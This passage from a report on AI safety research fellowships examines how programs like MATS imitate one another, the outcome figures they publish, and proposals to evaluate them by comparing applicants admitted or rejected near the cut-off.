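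No organiser seems to have said they built a fellowship from one of these documents. SPAR's founders thanked the Stanford group for materials it shared with them directly, which suggests that organisers learn at least as much from people they know as from published reports.

The evidence suggests that shared professional norms explain the similarities between programs better than copying does. Former staff of MATS, ERA and Pivotal now work on research programs at Constellation, a former ERA manager helps run Pivotal, and MATS employs people from several of the other programs. However, there is one acknowledged case of copying, by SPAR from a student program at Stanford, and one plausible but unacknowledged case, Pivotal's change of admissions rule.

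The gap between staff moves and copying is probably smaller than it looks, because job histories are public, while an organiser who adopts a schedule from a competitor's website leaves no trace. The two also overlap. When Simpson designs research management at Constellation, he may be applying what he regards as ordinary good practice or deliberately reproducing something that worked at Pivotal, and his biography would look the same either way.

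The balance also differs by feature. Shared staff are a good explanation for the spread of research managers, since several people have done that job at one program and then another. They are a
poor explanation for cohort length, since Pivotal kept its nine weeks under a co-director who had worked at ERA, and the Constellation team supports programs of four and five months even though some of its members learned the work in much shorter ones.

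## Is there evidence that the model works?

DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to imitate one another most when they can't easily tell what works. AI safety fellowships are in that position because their ultimate aim is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and nobody can observe that reduction directly. Organisers count jobs, papers and new organisations instead. Unless those counts show that one format works better than the others, organisers have little to go on except reputation, and MATS is the best-known program.

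### What the programs claim

MATS says about 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety and about 10% have co-founded organisations. LASR Labs tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos gives a figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations.

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, says that a quarter of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such roles or say how many graduates it counted. It reports that of the 342 alumni of its 2022 course, 123 were later working roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 at the start. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to work in the field when they applied. BlueDot says the course sped up the careers of those 85, and believes that most of the other 20 would not be in AI safety without it.

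MATS has explained some of its figures more fully than most programs have. In 2024, it surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, but only 49% had a job or internship in the field. The other 29% were working independently.

The missing replies add more uncertainty. If the 72 people who replied are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni. The true share doing alignment research could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing it, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

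MATS also asked what difference the program had made. The share who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS was also 78%. This combined figure is hard to interpret, because someone who chose "possibly" may have thought the paper would most likely have appeared anyway. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

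The survey is also some of the only evidence on which parts of the template matter. In it, 82% of alumni rated their peers as the most valuable part of the program or a significant one, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One alumnus complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk had taken a lot of time away from research. An organiser copying MATS would probably copy those milestones too, without knowing whether they help.

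Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, said that Apollo Research, which he leads, would not exist without the program. Another alumnus, a founder of the research organisation Timaeus, thought its research agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later. Founders are well placed to judge this, but adding up every program's successes would count some of them twice, because several programs may take credit for the same organisation. In a survey of AI Safety Camp's alumni, for example, Apollo was also listed among the projects they had worked on with people they met at the camp.

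### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs checked what 17 of them had published about their results. The 17 programs included MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR, ERA, Astra, Anthropic's fellowship, AI Safety Camp, and some courses, bootcamps and placement schemes.

None of the programs had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, or fixed its outcome measures before a cohort ran, which leaves a program free to choose whichever measure looks best afterwards. Two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Kairos had relied on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people when it raised its $50 million.

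The evaluator sympathised with the organisers, most of whom run small, fast programs and have no training in evaluation. The audit covered only published work, so it could not take account of Coefficient Giving's private reviews, and funders may have seen better evidence than the public has. ML4Good, a bootcamp organisation outside the 17, said the audit had prompted it to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gave a response rate, a full cost per outcome and an estimate for people who hadn't replied, and ML4Good had chosen the measures before surveying alumni. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good hoped to include one for its next cohort.

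AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, from January 2024, tried to estimate how many participants became safety researchers because of the camp. It tracked 101 people from three camps and found that 21 who had never published on AI or AI safety before did so afterwards, not counting their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101.

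A survey gave a wider range, from 1.6% to 17%. Four of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, but the rate would be only 1.6% if it had made no such difference to any of the other participants. Arb Research settled on 5–10%, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. It acknowledged that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so even the eight might have entered the field without it.

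Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the report, disclosed that Arb's two directors were alumni of the camp and had friends in that community. One of the directors, Gavin Leech, appears in the report as a typical researcher produced by the camp. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

By this measure, MATS would probably cost more than the camp. Ryan Kidd estimates that each additional fellow costs $40,800, which is above the camp's range even if none of the fellows would otherwise have entered the field. But MATS gives people far more training, and Arb did not try to measure how good the new researchers were, so the comparison doesn't show that the camp is better value. It does show why a program's organiser would want to know how many fellows would not have entered the field without it, as well as how many later work in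 the field.

### How a useless fellowship could look successful

The evaluator proposed comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out. In the full version of this method, called regression discontinuity, researchers plot applicants' later outcomes against their application scores and look for a jump at the cut-off. Applicants whose scores differ by a point or two are probably about equally able, so if those just above the cut-off do much better, the program is the likely reason.

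An invented example shows why the comparison matters. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places on a fellowship that has no effect. Of the applicants, 150 are strong candidates, who each have an 80% chance of working in AI safety 18 months later whether or not they get in. The other 850 each have a 20% chance. The organisers admit 90 of the strong candidates and 10 of the others. Near the cut-off they can't tell strong candidates from the others, so the last 20 people admitted and the first 20 rejected each include 15 strong candidates.

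| Group | People | Expected to work in AI safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All admitted | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| All rejected | 900 | 216 | 24% |
| Last 20 admitted | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| First 20 rejected | 20 | 13 | 65% |

Only the comparison of applicants near the cut-off shows that this fellowship achieved nothing. It could still truthfully advertise a placement rate of 74%, about three times the rate among the people it turned down.

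The evaluator suspected that something similar might be happening at MATS, where 30% of the alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated are the most likely to have found another way into the field. The suspicion is reasonable, but being willing to work unpaid doesn't get someone a mentor, and most alumni apparently did need some money to take part.

If a fellowship did help, applicants admitted just above the cut-off would differ from those rejected just below it. Suppose 17 of the last 20 admitted went on to work in AI safety, compared with 13 of the first 20 rejected. With so few people, that gap could easily be luck. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take roughly 70 people on each side, so the evaluator suggested that programs pool their data.

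Most of the data already exist. Programs keep application scores, and LinkedIn profiles and conference proceedings show where people work and what they have published. Rejected applicants would not need to answer a survey, though programs would need their consent or another legal basis to use their applications this way.

### Could MATS run this comparison?

MATS has a promising comparison group in the applicants on its waiting list. For summer 2026, it made about 120 offers and put around 63 more people on the list (MATS, 2026). It also has evidence that applications poorly predict who will do well. In three successive cohorts, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of their fellows. Coding test scores helped predict who got in, but not how mentors rated them.

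These figures partly reflect that MATS had already turned away weaker applicants, leaving less variation to explain. They support the assumption that people on either side of the cutoff are much alike, though they don't show that selection is worthless. The evaluator cited similar evidence from a senior researcher who had rated the promise of 60 junior researchers and later reassessed them. The two who turned out strongest had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

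MATS has no single cut-off for admission. It used a composite score to choose about 600 applicants for the final stage, but mentors hardly ever ranked those near the bottom. Someone just above the line had little more chance of becoming a fellow than someone just below it, so comparing them would reveal almost nothing about the program's effect. MATS would do better to compare the last people offered places in each stream with the first people on that stream's waiting list.

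Some applicants who narrowly miss out on MATS will join ERA, LASR Labs or Astra instead, so the comparison would partly measure how much better MATS is than those fellowships. That difference could be small even if fellowships are very useful.

Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants, including for ML4Good, raised a different problem. They expected the best three people in a cohort of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a comparison of applicants near the cut-off would leave those three out. The evaluator answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship, so a program may make more difference to people near the cut-off. Neither had data to show who was right. Comparing applicants near the cut-off would help a funder decide whether to pay for another ten places, but it couldn't show whether the whole program was worth running.

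### Speed, mentors and screening

Kidd replied to the audit that the main aim of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. If a fellow joins the field a year earlier than they otherwise would have, the field gains a year of their work. Kidd added that MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a job at a safety organisation, so the best applicants would presumably take such a job if they could get one. This suggests that the fellowship was their best option at the time, but it doesn't show how long they would otherwise have waited for a job. The evaluator pointed out that the near-miss comparison could measure this too, since it is easy to observe how long people take to find their first job in the field.

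Another commenter wanted stronger evidence than any study of past cohorts could provide. They suggested that MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round, then follow both the accepted and rejected applicants for several years. Randomisation would remove the doubt about whether the two groups were alike to begin with.

Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time, choose their own fellows and want only the best, so MATS would risk losing their goodwill. He also argued that admitting even slightly weaker fellows could waste the time of the most important mentors, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months to appear, when he expects transformative AI within a few years.

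These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. The evaluator replied that urgency strengthens the case for such a study, because it wouldn't deprive any mentor of a preferred fellow. The organisers could still choose an analysis that made them look good, so the evaluator recommended publishing the measures and methods before anyone looked at the data.

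Kidd wondered whether a panel of experts could provide faster feedback by judging fellows' research at the end of the program. MATS already collects mentors' ratings. *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* shows that the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts and did not visibly rise when MATS partly centralised its application reviews. It is hard to tell from these ratings whether fellows stayed about equally good or mentors adjusted their standards. Outside experts might be more consistent, but they would still need research by rejected applicants for comparison.

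A fellowship could save employers work even if it didn't change anyone's career, because getting in shows that an applicant has passed a hard selection process. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary and drew mainly successful alumni, so MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The answers still suggest that alumni value the credential and contacts at least as much as the training.

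The evaluator agreed that screening was a real service and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person without MATS. But a credential can also help a fellow beat an equally good applicant who just missed out on MATS to a job. That hire would count as a success for the program in the near-miss comparison, although the employer would have gained little beyond an easier search.

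### Can the field employ the people it trains?

A placement adds to the field only if the fellow would not have worked in it anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Surveys and comparisons with narrowly rejected applicants address the first condition. The second depends on whether AI safety is short of people or of jobs.

In May 2023, MATS responded to critics who thought that training programs were producing more would-be researchers than the field could employ. It called the concern real and important, but noted that its alumni had already started three teams or organisations that were hiring others, and it expected growing interest in AI to bring in more employers and funders. It also counted alumni who went back to universities or industry as successes if they did more work relevant to alignment or learned skills that could get them hired later. This definition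 of success is fair to individuals, but it is so broad that it makes a shortage of jobs hard to detect.

MATS also responded to the criticism that such programs supply companies with people who make AI more powerful. It said that most fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, and that it recruited mainly from communities already concerned about AI risk. This is a good reply, but it weakens the case that MATS brings new people into AI safety. Few alumni seem to have gone into capabilities work. In the 2024 survey, MATS eventually identified three from its early cohorts who said they worked on AI capabilities, two of them in pretraining at Anthropic.

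By 2026, the expected money had arrived, but the number of people in training had grown too. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's shortages, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programs that year. Żurek thought the field lacked senior mentors, experienced operators, field-builders and grantmakers, whom a junior research fellowship can't quickly supply.

The managers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 also had trouble finding supervisors. They expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, because AI systems were taking over more of it and experienced engineers were better than junior ones at spotting the systems' mistakes. Some thought a three-month project was too short to show whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would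 make a program much less like MATS. Shorter trials would produce less research but let managers assess four or five times as many candidates.

*AI safety undervalues founders* blames the shortage of jobs partly on funders' caution. It argues that grantmakers sometimes deliberately held back young organisations, and it cites an influential 2022 memo which warned that growing too fast would dilute the field's quality. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies were growing two- or threefold a year. Faster growth in AI safety would have created more jobs but not more supervisors.

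If junior researchers are plentiful, a high placement rate may mostly show which of them got the available jobs. Employers could test this by recording how long vacancies stay open, how often they readvertise and how many applicants they get for each hire. They could also explain why a search failed, or what they would have done if the person they hired had not applied. The evaluator found no public study of this kind and asked employers to share their hiring data so that one could be done.
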